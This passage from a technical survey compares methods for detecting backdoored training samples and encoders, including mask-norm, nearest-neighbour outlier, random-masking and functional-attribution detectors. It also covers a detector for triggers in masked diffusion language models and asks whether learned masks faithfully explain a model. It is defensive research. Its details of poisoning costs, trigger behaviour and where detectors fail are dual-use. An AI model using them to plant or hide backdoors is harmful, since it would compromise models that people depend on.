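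Mask size has worked better for detecting backdoored encoders than for detecting individual backdoored samples. DECREE (Feng, 2023) reconstructs a trigger for an encoder and measures the trigger's size with a variant of the L1 norm, much as Neural Cleanse does for a class. It separated backdoored encoders from clean ones with an AUROC of 99.8%, but it doesn't score individual images.

### Finding backdoored images by their neighbours

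The detectors that worked best in the CLIP study look for images with unusually isolated embeddings and don't use masks. Backdoored images share a trigger, so their embeddings cluster together, far from those of clean images. The detectors compare each image with a random batch of 2,048 samples. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, a batch contains on average only 0.2 backdoored images. A backdoored image's nearest neighbours in the batch are therefore almost always clean and far away, while a clean image usually has similar images nearby.

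The simplest detector, k-dist, uses the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour, with k = 16 by default. However, a clean image of an unusual subject can also be far from its neighbours. The simplified local outlier factor (SLOF) therefore compares this distance with the same distance for each neighbour:

SLOF(q) = (1/k) Σ_o dist_k(q) / dist_k(o)

Here q is the image being scored, o runs over its k nearest neighbours, and dist_k is the distance from a sample to its k-th nearest neighbour. Suppose k = 2 and the image is 0.8 away from its second neighbour. If its two neighbours are 0.2 and 0.4 away from their own second neighbours, the score is (4 + 2)/2 = 3, so the image is much more isolated than its neighbours. If those distances are also 0.8, the score is 1, and the whole region is sparse.

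Dimensionality-aware outlier detection (DAO) raises each ratio to a power that reflects how quickly the number of samples around that neighbour grows with distance. If this power were 2 for both neighbours in the example, the score would be (16 + 4)/2 = 10.

The next table gives the average AUROC over the ten attacks and the time to scan the dataset on four A100 graphics cards, with ResNet-50 as the encoder. The times exclude model training. SafeCLIP is a method for training CLIP safely, and the study used only its part that detects suspicious samples.

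| Detector | ResNet-50 | ViT-B-16 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-dist | 99.3 | 92.5 | 0.2 hours |
| SLOF | 99.4 | 92.4 | 0.2 hours |
| DAO | 99.4 | 91.5 | 0.2 hours |
| CD, large norms suspicious | 93.4 | 62.2 | 11.2 hours |
| SafeCLIP | 72.7 | 72.3 | 0.2 hours |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | 54.1 | 44.5 | 4.1 hours |

In the study, the local outlier detectors took about 15 minutes, so CD is roughly 45 times slower. An outlier detector runs the encoder once per image and then compares embeddings, while CD needs 100 forward and backward passes per image.

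Because so few images are poisoned, the difference in accuracy matters even where CD's AUROC is high. For the patch on ResNet-50, CD's AUROC was 97.17% and SLOF's was 99.86%. To catch 95% of the roughly 230 backdoored images, CD would flag 13.67% of the clean ones, or about 314,000, while SLOF would flag 0.25%, or fewer than 6,000.

The outlier detectors have weaknesses too. On ViT-B-16, all three scored between 69% and 72% against the clean-label attack. They also depend on k when many images are backdoored. At a poisoning rate of 10%, a batch contains about 200 images with the trigger, so all 16 nearest neighbours of a backdoored image can be backdoored too. SLOF's AUROC for the patch fell to 63.00%, but raising k to 256 restored it to 99.99%. The study describes such rates as unrealistic for web data, citing estimates that poisoning 0.01% of a dataset costs about $10 and poisoning 0.1%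 about $10,000.

Local intrinsic dimensionality, the growth rate that DAO uses as its exponent, also reversed its ranking in the study. Used alone to detect the patch, it had an AUROC of 99.29% at 0.01% poisoning and 0.29% at 1%.

To test the practical benefit, the researchers removed the 10% of samples with the highest DAO scores and retrained the ResNet-50 model. The attack success rate fell below 1% for seven of nine attacks. The exceptions were the Instagram filter, at 9.6%, and three triggers with several targets, at 15.0%. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed, partly because many of the removed samples were useless anyway, such as placeholders for images that were no longer available.

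The outlier scores also led them to a possible natural backdoor. CC3M contains 798 similar pictures with the same caption about a birthday cake with number-shaped candles. Using a method based on Neural Cleanse and CD, they reconstructed a trigger that made their model match 92.38% of ImageNet photographs with that caption. Two attempts to do the same for "great white shark" reached only 45.37% and 13.09%, but the comparison was not quite fair, because the cake search started from one of the cake pictures and the shark searches started from random values. Still, a trigger reconstructed from a public CLIP model trained on CC12M worked 98.92% of the time.

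### Progressive masking and functional attribution

Two detectors from 2026 use other signals, and neither was tested against CD.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BackdoorIDS*, replaced the learned mask with random masking. (The first author is Siquan Huang, not Hanxun Huang, who led the work on CD.) Their method divides an image into a 16×16 grid and covers the cells one by one in random order until three quarters are covered, recording the encoder's embedding after each step. A clean image's embedding changes gradually, but a backdoored image's embedding should stay almost constant while the trigger works, then jump when too little of the trigger remains. The method then clusters the embeddings and flags the image if there is more than one cluster.

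The method needs no training data, clean samples or sparsity weight, but the user must choose how close embeddings have to be to count as one group. In five tests, it caught between 82.75% and 97.00% of backdoored images, more than the two other detectors compared. It also flagged between 17.38% and 28.38% of clean images. Only 5% of the images in the test sets were backdoored, so only about 15% to 22% of the flagged images were backdoored. In the test with the lowest detection rate, the trigger worked on only 49% of the backdoored images that the method missed, compared with 90% of those it caught.

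BackdoorIDS assumes that when a trigger is active, the encoder's output depends very little on the rest of the image. If so, a preservation mask should be small, but the CLIP study found larger masks with ResNet-50. The two studies used different attacks on CLIP, so the results do not contradict each other directly. Running both methods on the same models would show whether the assumption holds.

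Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, test whether a small set of trusted samples can account for a prediction. Their method works as follows:

1. Draw many slightly altered versions of the model's weights.
2. For each version, measure the loss on every trusted sample.
3. Measure the loss on the new image too, using the model's original prediction as its label.
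4. Calculate how strongly the losses rise and fall together, and flag the image if the correlation is weak.

If the model recognises airplanes by their wings, a change that damages this ability raises the loss on all ordinary airplanes but has little effect on a horse that the model classifies as an airplane because of a checkerboard. For image classifiers, the method averages the correlations within each class and takes the highest average, because a clean airplane only has to correlate with other airplanes.

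Keenan and colleagues measured performance with a defence effectiveness rating:

DER = (fall in attack success − fall in clean accuracy + 1) / 2

The falls in attack success and accuracy are both fractions, and a rise in either counts as zero. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. One that cuts attack success from 100% to 5% but lowers accuracy from 93% to 88% scores 0.95. Clean images that are flagged count as errors, so false alarms reduce the rating.

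Across 25 combinations of attack and dataset with 5% poisoning, the new method's best version for scoring images one at a time averaged 0.93, while STRIP averaged 0.83 and Neural Cleanse 0.77. The ratings are somewhat too high for detectors that score individual images, including STRIP, because the researchers chose each one's threshold to maximise its rating, which a defender without labelled backdoored images could not do. At 0.1% poisoning, the new method averaged only 0.63, compared with 0.59 for the best alternative.

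Functional attribution is also slower than methods that only inspect a network's activations, because it needs repeated forward passes and gradients. Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to check samples that a faster detector has flagged. The method requires trusted samples, but they found that its performance declined only gradually when up to 5% of these carried the same trigger.

Two other recent comparisons do not help to rank CD either, because neither includes it. Pal and colleagues compared their method with four other detectors, and *IBD-PSC* (2024) uses STRIP, TeCo and SCALE-UP as baselines. DER values and AUROCs are on different scales, so the 0.93 cannot be compared with CD-L's original average of 96.45%.

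### Text and audio

*Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies input masking to language models, but without a learned mask norm. The models it studies generate text by filling in hidden tokens, which are words or parts of words. The paper's detector, UNMASK, measures how much hiding a token changes the model's prediction of the answer, and combines this with the probability that someone inserted the token without regard to its context.

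In 40 tests covering two attacks and four models, UNMASK caught an average of 99.3% of triggered inputs at a false positive rate of 5%. The best defence adapted from other kinds of model caught 54.8%. UNMASK also located the trigger in triggered inputs with over 99% accuracy. Masking suits these models because they are trained on text with hidden tokens, so a hidden token is a normal input for them, unlike the fill in a masked photograph.

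Image detectors can transfer badly to audio. *STEP* (2026) adapted SCALE-UP, the brightening test that Pal and colleagues built on, to a speaker recognition model by amplifying the sound. SCALE-UP scored about 50% against all seven attacks, no better than guessing, because amplification does not strengthen an audio trigger the way brightening can strengthen a visual one. STRIP did transfer to some attacks, with an AUROC of at least 99.97% against two triggers that add a sound to the recording. A mask norm for audio would need similar testing, starting with the choice of fill, because silence would cause the same problem with quiet passages as a black fill does with dark pixels.

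## Whether a mask shows what the model relies on

The mask norm can be a good detector even if the mask is a poor explanation, because detection only requires backdoored images to have smaller norms than clean ones. A search that kept the wrong 16 pixels of every triggered image and the wrong 300 of every clean one would still rank them perfectly. In all-to-all attacks, by contrast, a correct mask keeps both the animal and the checkerboard, so its norm is little help in detection.

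A high AUROC is therefore weak evidence that the masks show what the model relies on. That claim needs its own tests.

### Sufficient and necessary pixels

How a model combines its evidence affects which parts of an image preservation and deletion masks select. The table shows this for four simple models and an image with two patches, a and b, each of which equals 1 when visible and 0 when removed.

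| Model's output | Preservation mask keeps | Deletion mask removes |
|---|---|---|
| a | a | a |
| max(a, b) | a or b | both |
| min(a, b) | both | a or b |
| (a + b)/2 | both | both |

If a preservation mask keeps only patch a, the model may ignore b, or it may be able to use b instead. If a deletion mask removes both patches, the model may accept either one, or it may add their contributions. Neither mask alone shows fully how the model depends on the patches, but the two together distinguish all four models.

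Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, measured how much the two requirements differ in real classifiers. They ranked each image's pixels by estimated influence on the predicted class, then added them in that order to a blank image while removing them from the original. On average across three networks and three collections of photographs, about 4% of the image was enough to preserve the class. They had to add about 53% before the set of pixels was both sufficient and necessary and also gave the original confidence.

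In one photograph, a network recognised a washbasin with a confidence of 0.60. A very small set of pixels was enough to keep the classification, but with a confidence of only 0.04. A larger set, both sufficient and necessary, gave a confidence of 0.757. Matching the original 0.60 required 82% of the image, because the search had to add pixels that lowered the network's confidence.

Cognitive Distillation (CD) optimises the mask to reproduce the model's original logits, not just its predicted class. A clean image's mask may therefore include some pixels that help match those scores but that the model doesn't need to recognise the object.

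Kelly and Chockler also found that adding pixels can change a prediction. The model labelled one photograph "ladybug" and gave the same label when shown only a small part of it, but adding 10 or 20 pixels to that part (the paper gives both numbers) changed the label to "eft", a young newt. A mask that preserves a prediction thus shows what the model predicts with exactly those pixels visible, and a slightly larger mask may give a different answer.

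### Several masks for one image

Kelly and Chockler proved that deciding whether a set of pixels is a minimal explanation is co-NP-complete, so no known efficient method always works. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) solves relaxed versions of the problem for a similar reason. The search in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025) starts many times from different random divisions of the image, but its result is still only approximately minimal. Any practical mask therefore depends partly on the search method.

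In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) removed pixels from CIFAR-10 images one at a time until 5% remained. For one network, the remaining pixels were concentrated along the bottom border, as if the network relied mostly on that area. This happened because many pixels had tied and the program always broke ties in the same way. When they broke the ties at random, the remaining pixels moved towards the centre. A faster, gradient-based search found yet another pattern, with many pixels near the edges.

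Learned masks are also unstable, as Bansal and colleagues found when they changed the random seed.

Several masks can be correct for the same input. In the max(a, b) model, a mask that keeps a and one that keeps b are both correct, and a user who sees both learns more about the model. If the patches are the same size, the two masks also have the same norm, so the norm can be stable even when the mask is not. This is another reason to judge the mask and its norm separately.

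### When the fill changes the answer

A masked photograph looks unlike anything in an ordinary training set. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) showed that classifiers can respond to the masking itself. They covered 16×16 squares of ImageNet photographs in black. When they covered half of each image at random, a ResNet-50 often answered "maze", "crossword puzzle" or "carton". Its predictions changed quickly even when they covered the least relevant squares first. With a quarter of the image covered, most of its wrong answers were unrelated to the photograph.

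Changing the colour did not solve the problem. The dataset's average colour, one random colour per image and a random colour for every pixel all gave results similar to those with black. Blur reduced the bias but left information in the image, and Jain and colleagues could still roughly recognise photographs they had blurred completely.

They also tested learned masks, using Fong and Vedaldi's deletion objective with a black fill and one mask value per 16×16 square. They removed the squares that each mask marked as most important and counted how many predictions stayed the same. Removing random squares changed the predictions about as quickly.

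The masks may still have been informative. The test also used black squares, which disrupted the network's predictions wherever they were placed, so it could have missed a good mask. This had happened with LIME, a method that covers random parts of an image and fits a linear model to the results. LIME's explanations for the ResNet-50 also looked no better than random ones until Jain and colleagues retrained the network on images with half their squares missing. The retrained network's LIME explanations were clearly better than random ones, but Jain and colleagues did not repeat this test with learned masks.

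CD draws a new colour at every step, so the mask cannot be optimised for one particular colour. But a uniform area has a shape and edges whatever its colour, and the model may respond to those. If the fill pushes the model towards another class, the mask has to keep extra pixels to compensate. A strong trigger might need fewer extra pixels than an object such as a horse, though nobody has tested this. If so, missingness bias would widen the difference in norm between clean and backdoored masks and help detection, but the clean masks would include pixels that have little to do with recognising the object.

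Vision transformers don't need a fill, because they can leave out some of an image's squares. Jain and colleagues found that predictions then stayed stable or changed to related classes. However, each square is either present or absent, so gradient descent can't adjust it gradually, and they could not use this approach for learned masks. Retraining a network on masked images also reduces the bias, but the masks then explain the retrained network instead of the original one.

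The problem persists in recent models. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a brain scan that a vision transformer correctly classified as "tumor". Covering irrelevant areas in black changed the answer to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. Their remedy leaves the network unchanged and corrects its logits z:

z′ = Wz + b

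The matrix W and the vector b are chosen so that the corrected prediction for a masked image matches the original prediction for the whole image. The correction consistently reduced the bias in tests on images, text and tables, and often worked better than retraining. Filling the masked parts with average values gave inconsistent results.

The correction is meant to recover the original answer even when masking has removed the tumour. Because W and b are the same for every scan, they can undo a general shift towards "healthy" but cannot restore the evidence missing from a particular scan, so the correction does not hide a real dependence. The same correction could be added to a mask search, but its effect on mask norms is unknown.

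### Confident predictions from a few pixels

Carter and colleagues' main result challenges the idea that clean images need large masks. They looked for a small set of pixels S that keeps the probability of the predicted class above a threshold τ:

f_c(x_S) ≥ τ

Here x_S is the image with every pixel outside S replaced by the average colour. The search removes one pixel at a time, each time choosing the pixel whose removal reduces the probability least. It then restores pixels in reverse order until the probability reaches τ.

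On clean CIFAR-10 images, three ordinary networks needed on average only 2.2% to 2.5% of the pixels, or 22 to 26 out of 1,024, to stay 99% confident. A 4×4 trigger has 16 pixels. Four people classified images with 5% of the pixels left and were right 19.2% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The networks classified such images about as accurately as whole ones.

Carter and colleagues use the term "overinterpretation" for cases where a classifier finds strong evidence in pixels that mean nothing to a person. On ImageNet, the Inception v3 network needed an average of 9.1% of the image to stay 90% confident. In a photograph of a giant panda, those pixels included bamboo, and in one of a traffic light they consisted of sky.

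To check that these pixels carry real information, Carter and colleagues trained new networks on the reduced CIFAR-10 images alone. These networks scored between 92% and 95% on similarly reduced test images, nearly as well as networks trained and tested on whole images. However, the original network's prediction determined which pixels stayed, so the positions of those pixels alone could have revealed the class.

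Huang and colleagues found large masks for clean images, while Carter and colleagues found that 26 pixels are enough for a clean photograph. This is probably partly because the two methods preserve different outputs. Logits of 15, 12 and 11 give the same probabilities as 5, 2 and 1, but the difference would add 30 to CD's loss. Carter and colleagues' networks were also slightly more confident on the reduced images than on whole ones, which their search allows and CD penalises. Their pixels also have to work with only one fill colour, while CD's have to work with many.

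The searches differ too. Removing pixels one by one from a 32×32 image, trying every remaining pixel at each step, takes about half a million forward passes. CD takes 100 gradient steps, starting with most of the image visible, and may never reach such a small, scattered set of pixels.

The smoothness penalty also discourages scattered pixels, but it cannot explain the difference by itself. With CD's usual CIFAR-10 weights, and total variation averaged over the image, 25 isolated pixels have a total penalty of about 1.23, while a mask with a norm of 300 has a penalty of at least 3. If the 25 pixels reproduced the logits for every fill colour, they would have the lower loss. So either they do not, or the search fails to find them.

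The findings are therefore compatible, but they weaken the premise behind CD. Clean images get larger masks under CD's objective and search, but the model may not need all those pixels to recognise the object. A more thorough search might make detection worse by shrinking clean masks to the size of a trigger. Running Carter and colleagues' search on clean and triggered images from the same poisoned model would show whether their masks still differ in size.

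Their results also suggest where false alarms might occur. On ImageNet, Inception v3 needed an average of 1.1% of the image for bearskins (tall fur hats) but 40.0% for English foxhounds. On CIFAR-10, misclassified images needed fewer pixels than correctly classified ones. If CD's masks follow the same pattern, the clean images that a single threshold flags will mostly be misclassified or come from classes with small masks. Comparing each mask's norm with others from the same predicted class would reduce the false alarms caused by class differences, provided that poisoned images do not dominate the class.

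### How researchers score masks

Many studies judge masks by how well they locate objects, although that test has weaknesses. Phang and colleagues reduced the localisation error from 35.7% to 33.4% by training the classifier alongside the masking network and using many saved versions of the classifier. These changes also made the masks less specific to the model. Phang and colleagues point out that such masks show what could matter to any classifier, and may not explain a specific one.

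They also tried more realistic fills, using two networks that generate plausible content for the removed areas. With a fixed classifier, these fills raised the error from 36.1% to more than 39%. Forcing mask values to be 0 or 1 did not majorly improve results either. These results do not show which fill gives the most accurate explanation, because they too mostly measure localisation.

Insertion and deletion scores measure the model's response directly, but they can fail to show that a mask is too large. *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth* (2026) compares two masks for the same image of a digit, one of which includes features that the model clearly does not use. Their insertion scores were 0.981 and 0.986, and their deletion scores were both 0.118. The paper's own score, which penalises mask size, was 0.617 for the tighter mask and −0.019 for the larger one. This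 matters a great deal for CD because needless pixels directly increase the mask's norm.

A mask also gives little information about the relative importance of the pixels it leaves out. In *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026), pixels were restored in the order given by the mask, and the class probability levelled off after about half of them, a fraction that matched the average mask value. Once about 60% had been restored, a map made by covering one part of the image at a time gave better results than the mask.

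Every score of this kind depends on how the test removes pixels. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) therefore treats its scores as valid only for the type of change it used. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI scans, compares several removal methods. It fills the removed pixels with values darker or brighter than any in the test scans, fills them with each scan's darkest value, or makes a transformer ignore the removed squares.

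Masks still have an advantage over gradients. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) argues that methods that keep or remove parts of an image come closer to a faithful explanation, because they measure how the model behaves when the evidence changes. Recent studies support treating a mask as the result of one such experiment, on a particular set of pixels with a particular fill, but they do not show that the model relied on the same pixels when it saw the whole image.

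### Cues that nobody suspects

The user often does not know what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They counted a model as defective if adding the cue to other images moved more than 85% of them into that class, and as normal if none of the cues moved more than 10%.

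When an image contained the tag or the stripes, gradient-based maps highlighted them, even for normal models, which did not rely on them. For images without the cue, the maps gave no clear sign that the defective model was flawed. No method reliably exposed the blur.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a model for use. People who had not heard about the possible cues gave the defective model a median rating of 4 without explanations and 3 with any of three kinds of explanation, so the explanations made them more cautious but did not lead them to reject it. Among people who knew about the cues, only those using a method that tests concepts chosen in advance rejected the model, with a median rating of 2.

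The study did not include learned masks, but a user can check them for false alarms. If a mask keeps a hospital tag, the user can remove the tag and see whether the prediction changes. But a mask cannot show a cue that is absent from the image. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a saliency map of a misclassified test image could not reveal the patch responsible, because only training images contained it. The paper's method finds the training images that influenced the prediction and highlights the parts of them that mattered.

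CD partly avoids this problem because it can search the whole training set. Users can find images with unusually small masks by checking the norm, even if nobody suspects a trigger, and the masks may then show what those images have in common. This worked for blond hair and makeup in the face photographs. It works less well for triggers that cover the whole image, because people can recognise little in their faint, scattered masks.

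A model's builder can also deliberately make its explanations misleading, as Sridhar and colleagues note.

### Practical checks

Anyone who wants to use a mask as an explanation can test it in five ways:

1. **Change the fill.** Run the masked image with black, white, blurred and noisy fills, and with several random colours. If the prediction survives only with the kind of fill used in the search, the fill is part of the explanation.
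2. **Change the seed.** Repeat the search and compare the masks. If the norms agree but the masks do not, several parts of the image may be sufficient.
3. **Change α.** Repeat the search with half and double the sparsity weight. Pixels that stay in the mask throughout are safer to interpret than those that come and go.
4. **Learn a deletion mask too.** Comparing it with the preservation mask helps to show whether the model needs several regions together or can use any one of them.
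5. **Paste the kept pixels onto other images.** Count how often the model then gives the original prediction.

Masks from different seeds can be compared by converting each to a set of kept pixels, then dividing the number of pixels in both sets by the number in at least one. If two masks each keep 50 of 1,024 pixels and share 25, the overlap is 25/75, or 33%. Two random sets of that size would overlap by about 2.5%, so the masks agree much more than chance would predict, even though half the pixels each one keeps are missing from the other.

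The deletion and preservation masks should normally overlap as well. If they do not, removing the deletion mask's pixels changes the prediction even though all the preservation mask's pixels remain visible. Either visible pixels outside the preservation mask interfere, as in the ladybug photograph, or at least one mask depends on its fill or on an artefact like those found in 2017.

The most useful check for a suspected trigger is to paste the region the mask keeps into other images. Kelly and Chockler's definitions allow another image to fill the removed area, so we can require the kept region to preserve the prediction against many backgrounds. A checkerboard trigger should make the model classify most photographs as "airplane", while a weak shortcut, like the yellow patch in Pal and colleagues' cat photograph, should fail to carry its prediction over to other images.

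Two comparisons help interpret the result. Pasting a cut-out of the same shape, filled with pixels from an unrelated image, tests whether the outline alone changes the prediction. Pasting a random part of the original image, equal in size, tests whether the pixels the mask selected matter more than others. Even if the selected pixels affect the prediction far more than both, they may be a natural feature with as strong an effect as a tennis ball, rather than a backdoor trigger, so someone still has to look at them.

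These checks are too slow to run on every image but manageable for a short list. Five seeds, two other values of α and one deletion mask make eight searches per image. At 100 steps each, checking the 50 images with the smallest mask norms takes 40,000 forward and backward passes, fewer than one epoch of training on CIFAR-10 takes.
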